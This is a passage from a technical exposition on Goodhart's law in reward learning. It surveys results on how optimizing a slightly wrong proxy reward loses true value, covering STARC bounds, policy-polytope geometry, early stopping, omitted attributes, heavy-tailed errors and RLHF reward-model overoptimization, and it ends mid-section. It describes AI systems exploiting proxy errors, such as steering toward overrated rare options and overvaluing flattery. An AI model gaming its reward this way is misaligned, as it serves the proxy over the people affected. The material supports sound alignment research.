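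If U is 2.3 and d is 0.02, moving to any policy that scores higher on the proxy loses at most 4.6 per cent of the range. The formula has no term for optimization pressure. A weak search and an exhaustive one may end at different policies, but the same limit applies to both if those policies score higher on the proxy than the starting policy. The limit also applies to regret, the loss relative to the truly best policy, because a system that optimizes fully ends with the policy that scores highest on the proxy, and that score is at least as high as the truly best policy's.

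### Policies as points, rewards as directions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric account of what happens on the way to full optimization. It describes a policy by its visit frequencies, meaning how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later visits counting for less. A policy's total reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation.

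The visit frequencies of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, whose corners are policies that never randomize. A reward function is a direction in this space, and policies further in that direction earn more reward. Optimizing a proxy moves the policy through the polytope in the proxy's direction. Whether the true reward rises or falls depends on the angle between that movement and the true reward's direction.

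With one situation and three actions, the polytope is a triangle. Suppose a system plans someone's evenings, and a walk is worth 3 to her, a concert 6 and a trip to the casino 0. The proxy values the casino correctly but puts the walk at 5 and the concert at 4. The angle between the two directions is about 41 degrees, which corresponds to a STARC distance of 0.35. The system starts by choosing each activity a third of the time, then changes these shares in whatever way raises the proxy fastest.

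| Stage | Walk | Concert | Casino | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3 | 3 |
| Path meets the edge | 56% | 44% | 0% | 4.56 | 4.33 |
| Full optimization | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5 | 3 |

At first the system can move straight in the proxy's direction. The angle is less than 90 degrees, so the true reward also rises, mostly because the system is giving up the casino. Once the share of casino evenings reaches zero, the path has hit an edge of the triangle, and the system can raise the proxy further only by replacing concerts with walks. This raises the proxy by another 0.44 but lowers the true reward by 1.33, which leaves her no better off than at the start.

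A larger environment has many more boundaries, and the path turns each time it meets one, possibly in a direction that lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that when a system always takes the steepest route, the proxy reward gained per unit of movement never increases as it proceeds. Late in the search, the system is therefore moving at a wide angle to the proxy, and a direction that barely raises the proxy can easily lower a slightly different reward. This is their explanation of why the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimization pressure increases.

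The outcome for a particular person worsens in jumps as the proxy gets worse. If the proxy assigns 4 to the walk and 5 to the concert, the angle is 19 degrees and full optimization leads to a concert every evening, which is the best policy. Full optimization of any proxy less than 30 degrees from her true reward leads to the same policy. Just past 30 degrees, a proxy can assign the walk a slightly higher value than the concert, and the fully optimized policy then jumps to another corner of the triangle, which lowers her true reward by 3 out of a range of 6. Karwowski and colleagues describe a similar jump in an example with two situations and two actions. The STARC bound still holds because it accounts for the worst possible jump at each distance.

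### What the constant depends on

The geometry also explains the constant U. A step from one policy to another does not lower the proxy reward if it makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with the proxy's direction. If the true reward is θ degrees away from the proxy, such a step makes an angle of at most 90 + θ degrees with the true reward's direction. When the true reward vector has length 1, the step therefore loses at most its length times sin θ in true reward.

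No step can be longer than the polytope's longest diagonal, and the range of true reward is at least the polytope's narrowest width. The loss as a share of that range is therefore at most sin θ times the ratio of the diagonal to the width. Since d is sin(θ/2), sin θ is at most 2d, so a constant of twice that ratio is always large enough. The triangle has sides of 1.41 and a height of 1.22, so its constant is about 2.3.

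A long, thin polytope has a much larger constant. Suppose a household robot decides every day whether to play music, and an alarm goes off on one day in a thousand, whatever the robot does. The owner cares only that the robot answers the alarm, which is worth 1. The proxy also gives 1 for answering the alarm, but it adds 0.01 for playing music on an ordinary day. The STARC distance between the two rewards is only 0.005. Yet on the proxy, a robot that always plays music and never answers the alarm earns about 0.01 a day, while one that answers the alarm but never plays music earns 0.001. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, even though its true reward is zero.

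In this environment U must be at least 200, and an even smaller error in the value of music shows that U must be about 2,000. U must be this large because the robot's behaviour so rarely affects the one thing the owner cares about. A robot that fully optimized the proxy would both play music and answer the alarm, losing nothing. The loss occurs when a robot trades one for the other without finding the policy that does both.

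Skalse and colleagues derive their constant differently, but it has similar components. They show that the values the standardized rewards assign to any one policy differ by at most a multiple of d. This multiple includes 1/(1 − γ), because an error in a reward can recur at every step. They double the result, since the proxy may overstate the new policy's value and understate the old one's, and then convert it into a share of the range of true reward. They prove that a constant exists for each environment but not that it is small, and they give no value for a realistic environment.

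A matching lower bound also holds. For any true reward and proxy, there are two policies such that the second scores at least as high as the first on the proxy but earns at least L × range × d less true reward, where L is another positive constant. For example, under the proxy that assigns 4 to the walk and 5 to the concert, a walk every evening scores 4, and a mixture of 79 per cent concerts and 21 per cent casino trips scores 3.95. Moving from the mixture to the walks raises the proxy reward but cuts the true reward from 4.74 to 3.

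The lower bound means that any two rewards with a large STARC distance disagree substantially about at least one pair of policies. A more lenient measure that rated such rewards as harmlessly different therefore couldn't have an equally good guarantee. Skalse and colleagues also show that any measure with both bounds agrees with theirs up to constant factors. But the lower bound only guarantees that some improvement on the proxy is harmful. A full search needn't find that improvement, and with this proxy it finds the concert.

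### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this rise and fall is. They used grids with sides of 2 to 14 squares, grids with a cliff where the agent slips half the time, branching trees, and random environments with up to 512 situations. In each, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending in increasing amounts of the other. They also varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99 and set a random share of the rewards to zero.

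They varied optimization pressure in two ways. The first method added a bonus for randomness to the proxy and gradually shrank the bonus. The second used a Boltzmann-rational policy and gradually made it less noisy. Both start close to random behaviour and end close to the proxy's best policy. In the evening example the two methods coincide, and the true reward rises from 3 to a peak of about 3.9 before returning to 3.

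The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. The choice between the two methods made little difference. In further experiments on random environments, proxies further from the true reward tended to produce earlier peaks and larger falls. Falls were also somewhat larger for far-sighted agents than for short-sighted ones. The number of situations had no significant effect, so there was no sign that larger environments are safer.

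The 19.3 per cent figure counts only falls from a peak, so it leaves out proxies that raised the true reward a little and then left it far below the best possible level. Most of the falls were also small. A line fitted to the results for different discount factors puts the average fall at about 0.3 per cent of the range for the most short-sighted agents and 1 per cent for the most far-sighted. The proxies were random blends, whereas a value learner's errors follow from its mistakes about people. These experiments don't show whether such errors are more or less harmful than random ones.

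### Stopping before the fall

If the true reward rises and then falls, a system could avoid the fall by stopping in time. It can't observe the true reward, but Karwowski and colleagues show that it can find a safe stopping point from the proxy alone if its designers know an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards.

Consider a small step that makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. If the true reward may lie up to θ degrees from the proxy, the step could make an angle of up to φ + θ with the true direction. It can lower the true reward only if that sum exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as saying that cos φ is less than sin θ. The system can calculate cos φ, because it equals the proxy reward gained per unit of movement divided by the length of the proxy. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as

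proxy reward gained ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy,

where the length counts only the part of the proxy that affects the ranking of policies. If the gain per unit of movement never rises along the path, every later step would fail the test as well. Among the policies on the path, the stopping point then has the best guaranteed true reward.

In the evening example, the proxy's length is 3.74. Each unit of movement raises the proxy reward by 3.74 before the path meets the edge and by 0.71 afterwards. If the designers know that the angle is at most 41 degrees, the threshold is 2.45, so the system stops at the edge, where the true reward peaks. If they believe that the angle is at most 10 degrees, the threshold is 0.65, so the system continues until it chooses a walk every evening. That would be the right choice if the angle were within 10 degrees, because every reward that close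 to this proxy ranks the walk above the concert. Since the real angle is 41 degrees, she loses 1.33. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the assumed limit on the angle is too small, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

A correct but cautious limit can also leave her worse off than full optimization would. Suppose the walk had really been worth 6 to her and the concert 3. This reward is 19 degrees from the proxy, well within the limit of 41. Stopping at the edge would have given her 4.67 an evening, while full optimization would have given her 6.

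In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but stopping early lost a considerable amount of true reward. The table gives these losses when the system optimized with Boltzmann noise. The mean losses with the other method were within about two percentage points of these.

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42% |
| Grid with one cost-free path | 41% | 37% |
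| Plain grid | 31% | 22% |
| Tree | 21% | 9% |
| Random | 10% | 0.1% |

Early stopping sometimes increased reward, by as much as 60 per cent in one of the grids with a penalty-free path. When full optimization would have lowered the true reward, a fitted line suggests that early stopping helped on average only if the drop would have exceeded about 21 per cent of the range. The fit is loose, but most drops were far smaller than that. Karwowski and colleagues recommend early stopping mainly when avoiding a drop is essential.

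The rule is more attractive if the system can ask for more information when it stops. At the edge of the triangle, the only open question is whether she prefers walks or concerts, and one honest answer would settle it. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a system which alternates between optimizing its proxy and improving it reaches the best policy under the true reward after finitely many requests, if each request yields a better proxy and a correct new limit on the angle, and the limits shrink towards zero.

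Finding a correct limit is the hard part. Skalse and colleagues tried to estimate STARC distances by sampling in Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. In one comparison, between a reward and a potential-shaped version of it, the true distance was zero, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. Sampling noise probably caused the error, since it can only increase the estimate. Their estimates still put the five rewards in the expected order of similarity, but a stopping rule depends on the size of the angle, and this estimate would have stopped optimization far too early.

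### Accurate on the data, wrong where the search leads

Many reward learners train on rated examples of behaviour instead of working backwards from choices. Designers judge them by their average error on similar held-out examples. Skalse and colleagues object that this test guarantees accuracy only for the kind of behaviour in the test set. Optimizing the learned reward changes the system's behaviour, and the reward may not be accurate for the new behaviour.

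The evening planner shows how badly this can go. The woman chooses her own evenings with Boltzmann noise and a β of 1, so she goes to a concert 95 per cent of the time, takes a walk 4.7 per cent of the time, and visits the casino about once in 425 evenings. She rates each evening afterwards. The learned reward is correct for walks and concerts, but it values the casino at 7 when the true value is 0. Its average error over her evenings is 7/425, about 0.016, or less than 0.3 per cent of the range.

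A system that fully optimizes this reward sends her to the casino every night and loses the entire range. With less optimization pressure, the result depends on how many rare evenings the search finds. Suppose the system uses best-of-n selection on evenings drawn from her own habits.

| Candidates (n) | Chance of the casino | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 5.84 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 5.97 |
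| 10 | 2.3% | 5.86 |
| 100 | 21% | 4.74 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.57 |

The learned reward, its average error and the environment are the same in every row. A little selection helps her, because it replaces some walks with concerts. More selection mostly leads to the one option that the data hardly covered and the learner overrated.

A low enough average error limits the loss from optimizing the proxy, but how low it must be depends on how often the rarest option appears in the data. Suppose the data include every action in every situation with a frequency of at least q. If the average error is ε, the error in any one case is at most ε/q. In the evening example, the proxy can therefore overrate one policy and underrate another by at most ε/q per evening, so optimizing it loses at most 2ε/q. With q at 1/425, an average error of 0.016 allows a loss of 14, which is more than the whole range. Guaranteeing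 a loss of at most 5 per cent of the range would take an average error below 0.00035.

Conversely, if an option is worse than the best one by g and appears in the data with frequency q, a learned reward can rank it first with an average error only slightly above q × g. For the casino, q × g is 6/425, or about 0.014. Whatever average error the designers accept, even a very bad option can become the system's first choice if it is rare enough in the data.

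Frequencies add up to 1, so in an environment with a million combinations of situation and action, at least one must have a frequency of a millionth or less. Competent behaviour makes some combinations even rarer. If the woman's β were 2, she would visit the casino about once in 163,000 evenings, and the same mistake about its value would raise the average error by only 0.00004.

A learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning is partly protected here, because it takes the rarity of casino evenings as evidence that she dislikes them. But this inference relies on the human model, and it fails if she doesn't know that an option exists, as it does with Freedman and colleagues' peanut buyer.

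### Comparing the measures

All four proxies below are for the same woman, whose true rewards are 3 for a walk, 6 for a concert and 0 for the casino. Each proxy's error is averaged over her own evenings, with a β of 1.

| Proxy (walk, concert, casino) | Average error | Largest error | STARC distance | True reward lost under full optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 60, 0 | 52.6 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
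| 4, 5, 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 5, 4, 0 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 3, 6, 7 | 0.016 | 7 | 0.79 | 6 |

The proxy with the lowest average error causes the greatest loss, and the one with the highest causes none. A proxy's largest error is a better guide to the loss. Even under full optimization, the loss per evening is at most twice the largest error, because this measure covers options that the data leave out. But a harmless change of scale also counts as a huge error by this measure, and whether an error of 1 is small depends on how much is at stake for the person.

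EPIC, the older distance between rewards, has a similar weakness. Skalse and colleagues prove that it also limits the loss, but only relative to the length of the reward when its numbers are treated as a vector. A reward of 900 for one step and −1,000 for the next has a length of about 1,345, even if the best and worst policies differ by only 5. A loss that is tiny compared with 1,345 can still be as large as the entire difference between those policies.

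STARC distance tracked actual losses better than EPIC did in an experiment on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, each with 32 situations and four actions. Skalse and colleagues measured the regret from fully optimizing one reward in place of the other. This regret had a correlation of 0.86 with a standard version of STARC distance and 0.78 with EPIC. A version of STARC that measured length slightly differently reached 0.87, though the best choice of version isn't settled.

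Of these measures, a small STARC distance gives the most useful protection against full optimization, provided that U isn't too large and the system acts in the environment for which the distance was small. A value learner can't check the distance directly, since that would require the true reward, so it has to rely on a guarantee from the inference step. Skalse and Abate proved that with a slightly wrong discount factor, inference can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 without further assumptions about the reward. Even in the evening planner's triangle, where U is only about 2.3, a distance of 0.5 allows the loss of the entire range.

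## How wider options and extreme outcomes enlarge the loss

The bounds on the loss from a slightly wrong reward hold for one fixed environment. A more capable system has options that the people it learned from never had. It can carry out plans nobody has tried, buy things they couldn't afford and change conditions they had to accept. Its choices then depend on how the inferred reward scores outcomes that never occurred in the behaviour it learned from.

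*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law. In the regressional form, choosing whatever scores highest on the proxy also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. In the extremal form, optimization pushes the world into a region where the proxy and the goal are no longer correlated. The causal form arises when someone raises the proxy without affecting the goal, as when a teacher changes students' test scores. The adversarial form arises when other people exploit the proxy for their own purposes. A wide search over options is enough to produce the regressional and extremal forms.

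Suppose the true values of plans and the learner's errors about them follow independent bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-scoring plan out of 1,000 has a proxy score of about 4.6 but a true value of only 2.3. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact proxy can avoid this effect. The effect alone is disappointing but not disastrous, because the chosen plan is still far better than a typical one.

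Errors at the extremes can do real damage. Suppose x hours of exercise a week are worth x − 0.05x² to someone who has never done more than three. Over that range, the straight line 0.85x + 0.075 is within 0.075 of the true value, so a learner might well settle on it. A system that optimizes the straight line will arrange as much exercise as it can.

| Most hours the system can arrange | Value on the straight line | True value |
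|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 5 |
| 20 | 17.1 | 0 |
| 40 | 34.1 | −40 |

The inferred reward is the same in every row, and only the system's reach differs. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, where a simple model fits the region its data came from but fails outside it. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the relationship itself changes. For example, wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so even a perfect model of the lower air would give wrong predictions higher up.

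### What behaviour leaves open about new outcomes

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) examines how freely a learner can assign rewards to outcomes it hasn't seen. A Boltzmann-rational person's actions reveal nothing about the value of situations she can't reach, and a perfectly rational person's actions also reveal little about situations she could reach but doesn't. The learner may assign an enormous reward to a place she never visits, as long as it also assigns a large enough penalty to the route there to explain why she stays away. A system that finds another route would collect the reward without the penalty.

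Much smaller changes also cause trouble. The paper proves that, under standard human models such as Boltzmann rationality, for every true reward there is another that predicts the same behaviour in the learning environment but can be chosen to give any value to each action whose consequences differ in the new one. For example, if a button has never done anything, a person's behaviour doesn't show whether she would like what it does after a system rewires it. Skalse and Abate showed that even a correct human model therefore can't guarantee that a reward will transfer. They noted in earlier work that a change only in where the system starts is an exception, if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

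The choice among these rewards depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of reward function it favours when several fit. A preference for simple functions rules out hidden fortunes behind expensive roads, but it also favours the straight line in the exercise example.

Even without any ambiguity, some environments amplify the difference between two rewards. If the rewards differ by 0.01 for each unit of some good, they differ by at most 0.1 on plans involving up to ten units. Once a system can produce a million units, the difference can reach 10,000. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* accounts for this in its bound for imperfect experts, which uses the expert's largest loss of true reward in any environment under consideration. A single environment that magnifies the expert's mistake therefore loosens the guarantee for all of them.

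### Logarithmic and linear returns

Whether a disagreement of this kind is costly depends on the shape of the person's true values. Suppose a system divides her budget among several goods, and her returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of a good adds the same amount of value. Let w_j be the true weight on good j, with the weights adding up to 1, and let f_j be the share of the budget that the system spends on it. Apart from terms that don't depend on the split, her utility is the sum of w_j ln f_j, and the best policy is to make the shares equal to the weights. A system with estimated weights ŵ_j spends in those proportions instead, and she loses

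Σ w_j ln(w_j / ŵ_j).

This is the KL divergence between the true and the estimated weights. Here it measures a cost, not optimization pressure.

The table covers a case in which a person values two goods equally but one arrives later. As in the discounting example, the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95 when the true one is 0.90. The last column gives the cut in her whole budget that would hurt her as much as the bad split between the two goods does.

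| Delay in steps | Inferred value of the later good, relative to the true one | Its share of the budget | Loss | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7% | 48.6% | 0.0004 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 58.2% | 36.8% | 0.036 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 33.9% | 25.3% | 0.14 | 13% |
| 50 | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.72 | 51% |
| Good left out | 0 | 0 | unbounded | 100% |

Utility is nearly flat around the best split, so small errors reduce it very little, and halving a small error cuts the loss to about a quarter. The formula doesn't include the size of the budget, so a system with a thousand times more money would lose her no more utility, although 51 per cent of a larger budget is more money.

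Linear returns are different because every unit of a good is worth as much as the last, so the system should spend everything on whichever good gives the most value per pound. If the two goods are equal, underrating one loses nothing. Suppose instead that the good that arrives after fifty steps is worth 1 per pound and an immediate alternative is worth 0.07. The learner values the later good at 0.067, so it spends the whole budget on the alternative and loses 0.93 per pound, which is 93 on a budget of 100 and 930,000 on a budget of a million.

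Most of what people buy for themselves probably has diminishing returns. Linear returns suit cases such as saving lives, where the thousandth life matters as much as the first. But diminishing returns alone don't make leaving out a good ruinous. If each good is worth the square root of its amount, leaving out one of two equal goods loses 29 per cent of the attainable value. In the logarithmic case, the loss is unbounded because utility falls without limit as the amount of either good approaches zero. This is a reasonable model for necessities such as food or air, but not for cinema tickets.

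### Leaving something out altogether

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study omission in a more general model. A person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. She gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

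Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' limited attention keeps the sum of the four attributes' squares at or below 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the proxy includes only those two. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1 and diversity and well-being each start at 7, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy keeps rising after that point, and the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

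The damage in this case is modest because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the damage can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, for any chosen level of utility, however low, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact. This roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Fully optimizing any fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute then takes utility below the chosen level.

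Compactness guarantees that one of the good-enough states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can slightly lower an attribute the proxy omits and use the freed resources to raise one it includes. The new state has a higher proxy score than every good-enough state, so a robot that fully optimizes the proxy can't end in any of them. The proof doesn't depend on the robot's search method.

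Diminishing returns help to meet the compactness condition. They are sufficient if the value of a further unit of each attribute, relative to the resources it requires, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, and if some technical restrictions hold. The budget example with logarithmic returns also satisfies the condition if one measures each good by the logarithm of its amount. Linear returns don't satisfy it, and a proxy that includes only the most valuable good can then be perfect, because she should spend nothing on the others.

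In the model, the robot can trade any attribute against any other, and its proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the person can replace the proxy often enough and the robot wastes nothing, each step can leave the person better off. The theorem therefore applies to fixed goals and very thorough optimization. It doesn't show that every incomplete goal does harm from the start, and in the content example, optimization helped at first.

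### Rare but enormous errors

An inferred reward may include everything that matters and still be very wrong about a few outcomes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. They find that the effect of selecting for a high total depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases. The error is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for financial returns, whereas a bell curve is light-tailed.

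Suppose V follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If X is independent of V and follows the same curve, outcomes with a proxy reward of 10 have an average true value of 5, and those with a proxy reward of 100 have an average of 50. Very large values of either component are so rare that a high total most likely comes from both being fairly high. Now suppose instead that X has a heavy tail, exceeding any number x above 1 with probability 1/x². Outcomes with a proxy reward of 10 then have an average true value of only about 0.3, and those with a proxy reward of 100 have an average of about 0.03. A single huge error is now much more likely than a high true value, so strong selection on the proxy reward selects outcomes with large errors and an average true value near 0.

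Designers often try to prevent this by limiting the KL divergence from the starting policy, hoping that a system that behaves almost as before can't go far wrong. Kwa and colleagues prove that this limit doesn't control heavy-tailed errors. In an example with the same heavy-tailed X, which averages 2 under the starting policy, the system raises the frequency of errors above some size t to 10/t and otherwise leaves the policy's proportions unchanged.

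| Size of error (t) | Frequency at the start | New frequency | New average error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 21.8 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 22.0 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 22.0 | 0.00015 |

Suppose the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, and a system chooses outputs with an error of about t with probability 10/t. This adds about 10 to the average error. The larger t is, the less often the system needs such outputs, and the smaller its KL divergence from the original policy. Replacing the 10 with a larger number raises the average error by any amount desired. If the error instead had an exponential tail, the divergence would be about 10 however large t was. One can prove that whenever the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily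 small KL divergence. If the true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its average.

This outcome is catastrophic only in the mild sense, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot can cause a catastrophe in the severe sense. For a chatbot, a mild catastrophe may mean only that further training was wasted, but failing to improve on the starting policy is a poor result if that policy was already dangerous.

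Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the designers weaken the penalty on KL divergence. This can fail if V and X are not independent. Suppose the proxy is exactly right about every outcome whose true value is more than 1 from the average, and its errors on the rest follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. This proxy is unbiased, and more accurate than one with such errors on every outcome. Yet strong selection picks middling outcomes with large errors, because an error of 10 is far more common than a true value of 10. The average true value levels off at 1 (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0), while with the less accurate proxy it would keep rising.

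To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, networks that score text according to learned human preferences. The smaller had 1.4 billion parameters, and the larger, Starling, had 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's for 16,000 texts from a language model. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely finds extreme cases, the researchers also ran an automated search for text that Starling would overrate. Using the best result 1 per cent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 and require a KL divergence of 13.35. With the same divergence, a system could produce only the top one in about 600,000 of its ordinary outputs.

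These tests are evidence of light tails in two small models. They measured the distribution of the proxy reward, not of its error, although a light-tailed sum of two heavy-tailed parts would be unusual. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the results may not apply to other reward models or to systems that act in the world. A model with finitely many possible inputs can't strictly have a heavy tail, so the question is whether large errors follow a heavy-tailed pattern over the range that a system can reach.

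Even with heavy-tailed errors, training may not find the harmful policies. Kwa and colleagues think it is likely to if designers hold the KL divergence at a fixed level. In their informal model, the system can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how large an error it exploits. Once the proxy reward is high, the system can raise it further by exploiting larger errors, even though staying at the fixed divergence means lowering the quality of its ordinary responses.

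El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They too find that which law holds depends on the tail of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, don't assume that the error is independent of the goal, and they show that the relationship between the two also matters. In one of their cases, the goal averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and errors tend to be larger when the goal is smaller. Among outcomes with an error of 100, the goal averages 0.02. Maximizing the proxy therefore drives the goal to its minimum of 0, which is worse than the average of 1 without optimization.

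### Which kind of error a wrong bias model leaves

A value learner's errors could be independent noise, wrong weights, omissions, or a tendency to overvalue whatever exploits a human mistake. The theorems lead to very different predictions for these cases.

Independent noise is the most benign kind of error, at least if its tail is light, and it describes errors from too few observations fairly well. But a wrong bias model tends to produce errors with a pattern. If the learner is wrong about a person's patience, its errors vary with the delay of each reward, and if it is wrong about what she notices, they vary with how conspicuous each option is. The theorem about light-tailed, independent errors therefore offers little reassurance about these patterned errors.

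The discounting mistake produces wrong weights. With logarithmic returns, these cause little loss over short delays, but each further step eventually adds about 0.027 to the loss. At 200 steps the loss reaches 4.7, as bad as losing 99 per cent of the budget, so over a long enough horizon a wrong weight has nearly the same effect as an omission.

Other mistakes lead more directly to omissions from the learned reward. For example, a learner that mistakes a person's short planning horizon for indifference to distant outcomes may give those outcomes almost no weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is then relevant if the system never revises the reward and the neglected outcomes can become bad enough.

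Overvaluing options that exploit a person's mistake may be worse, because new options make the error itself larger. Suppose someone treats every small chance as if it were at least 1 in 100. She pays 50 pence for a ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning £100, because it seems worth £1, though it is really worth 10 pence. A learner that assumes she judges odds correctly has to attribute the purchase to her tastes, so it infers that she enjoys such tickets. If a system then looks for whatever she would find most attractive, it might offer a 1 in a million chance of £1,000, which seems to her worth £10 but is really worth a tenth of a penny. The overvaluation has grown from tenfold to ten-thousandfold, although neither her bias nor the learner's assumption about it has changed.

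In this example the error is largest where the true value is smallest, much as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's harmful case. Other biases lead a system to undervalue good options. If someone underestimates how much she enjoys exercise, a system that learns from her choices will miss opportunities, but it won't seek out anything harmful. A search for high scores finds overvalued options much more readily than undervalued ones, so the same average error does more damage when it overstates value than when it understates it.

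### Whether the tolerance for error narrows

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report a common argument in AI safety that better optimization will amplify the harm from badly specified goals unless specification improves as well. A more detailed version starts from the observation that good things often come together. A doctor who wants patients to report feeling well usually has to make them well, but with strong enough drugs the doctor could get the same reports from patients who are still sick. A system with limited abilities can therefore do well with a rough proxy, because it can't raise the proxy without raising most of what the proxy leaves out. As its abilities grow, it can separate more of these things, and smaller errors become unsafe.

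The examples above only partly support this argument. With linear returns, the error that keeps the loss below a fixed amount shrinks in inverse proportion to the budget. With logarithmic returns, it doesn't shrink at all. The exercise example falls between them. Suppose the learner knows that the value of x hours has the form x − cx² and has to estimate c, whose true value is 0.05. If she can exercise for at most 14 hours a week, her loss is only 0.8 even when the learner's estimate is zero. If she can exercise for 40 hours, an estimate of zero leads to a loss of 45, and the learner needs an estimate of at least 0.035 to keep the loss below 1. Raising the limit past 40 hours doesn't change that requirement, because a system with an estimate of 0.035 would choose only about 14 hours. Wider options reduce the tolerable error mainly when they expose something that the learner has left out or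 modelled with the wrong shape.

One reply to the argument is that value learning should improve along with other abilities. A more capable system could model human bias better, so the actual error would shrink along with the permitted error, and safety would depend on which shrinks faster. This is plausible for mistakes that show up as bad predictions. It is less convincing for mistakes in separating values from biases, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even perfect knowledge of behaviour doesn't determine how to separate them.

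Critics can also reject the premise that attributes always compete. Better medicine can make people healthier, richer and happier at once, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model rules out such gains once resources are fully in use. This objection is strong when optimization is weak or moderate. It weakens as optimization pressure increases, because a thorough search uses up the improvements that help everything, leaving trade-offs.

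Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance where further optimization becomes harmful. That would require knowing how the proxy's error is distributed compared with the true goal. If developers could describe the true goal precisely enough to work this out, they wouldn't need a proxy. Maier and colleagues add that human preferences are so complex that the error can grow in many directions the proxy doesn't constrain. They therefore consider harmful over-optimization a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and call for a limit on how far developers optimize such systems.

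Their premise about ignorance is stronger than their inference from it to a default. Not knowing the tail of an error isn't evidence that the tail is heavy, and they acknowledge that the results they rely on cover specific families of distributions. Safety also doesn't require knowing the exact breaking point. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs only an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, though it works within a fixed environment and a valid limit is hard to obtain. The proposed cap on optimization similarly requires at least a rough lower bound on the breaking point, because without one developers can't tell whether a given cap is low enough.

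## Experiments that increase optimization against biased human feedback

Most chatbots learn part of their behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they think is better. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they picked, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Researchers can increase the optimization pressure and separately check whether the answers are good, so RLHF offers a practical test of the theory.

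RLHF includes a model of the human rater. Developers usually assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), where r is an answer's quality. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann rationality with two options. It allows for random mistakes, but not for raters who like being flattered. If raters do favour flattery, the reward model will treat it as part of quality.

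### Errors from limited data

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how answer quality changes as optimization pressure rises. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always picking the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

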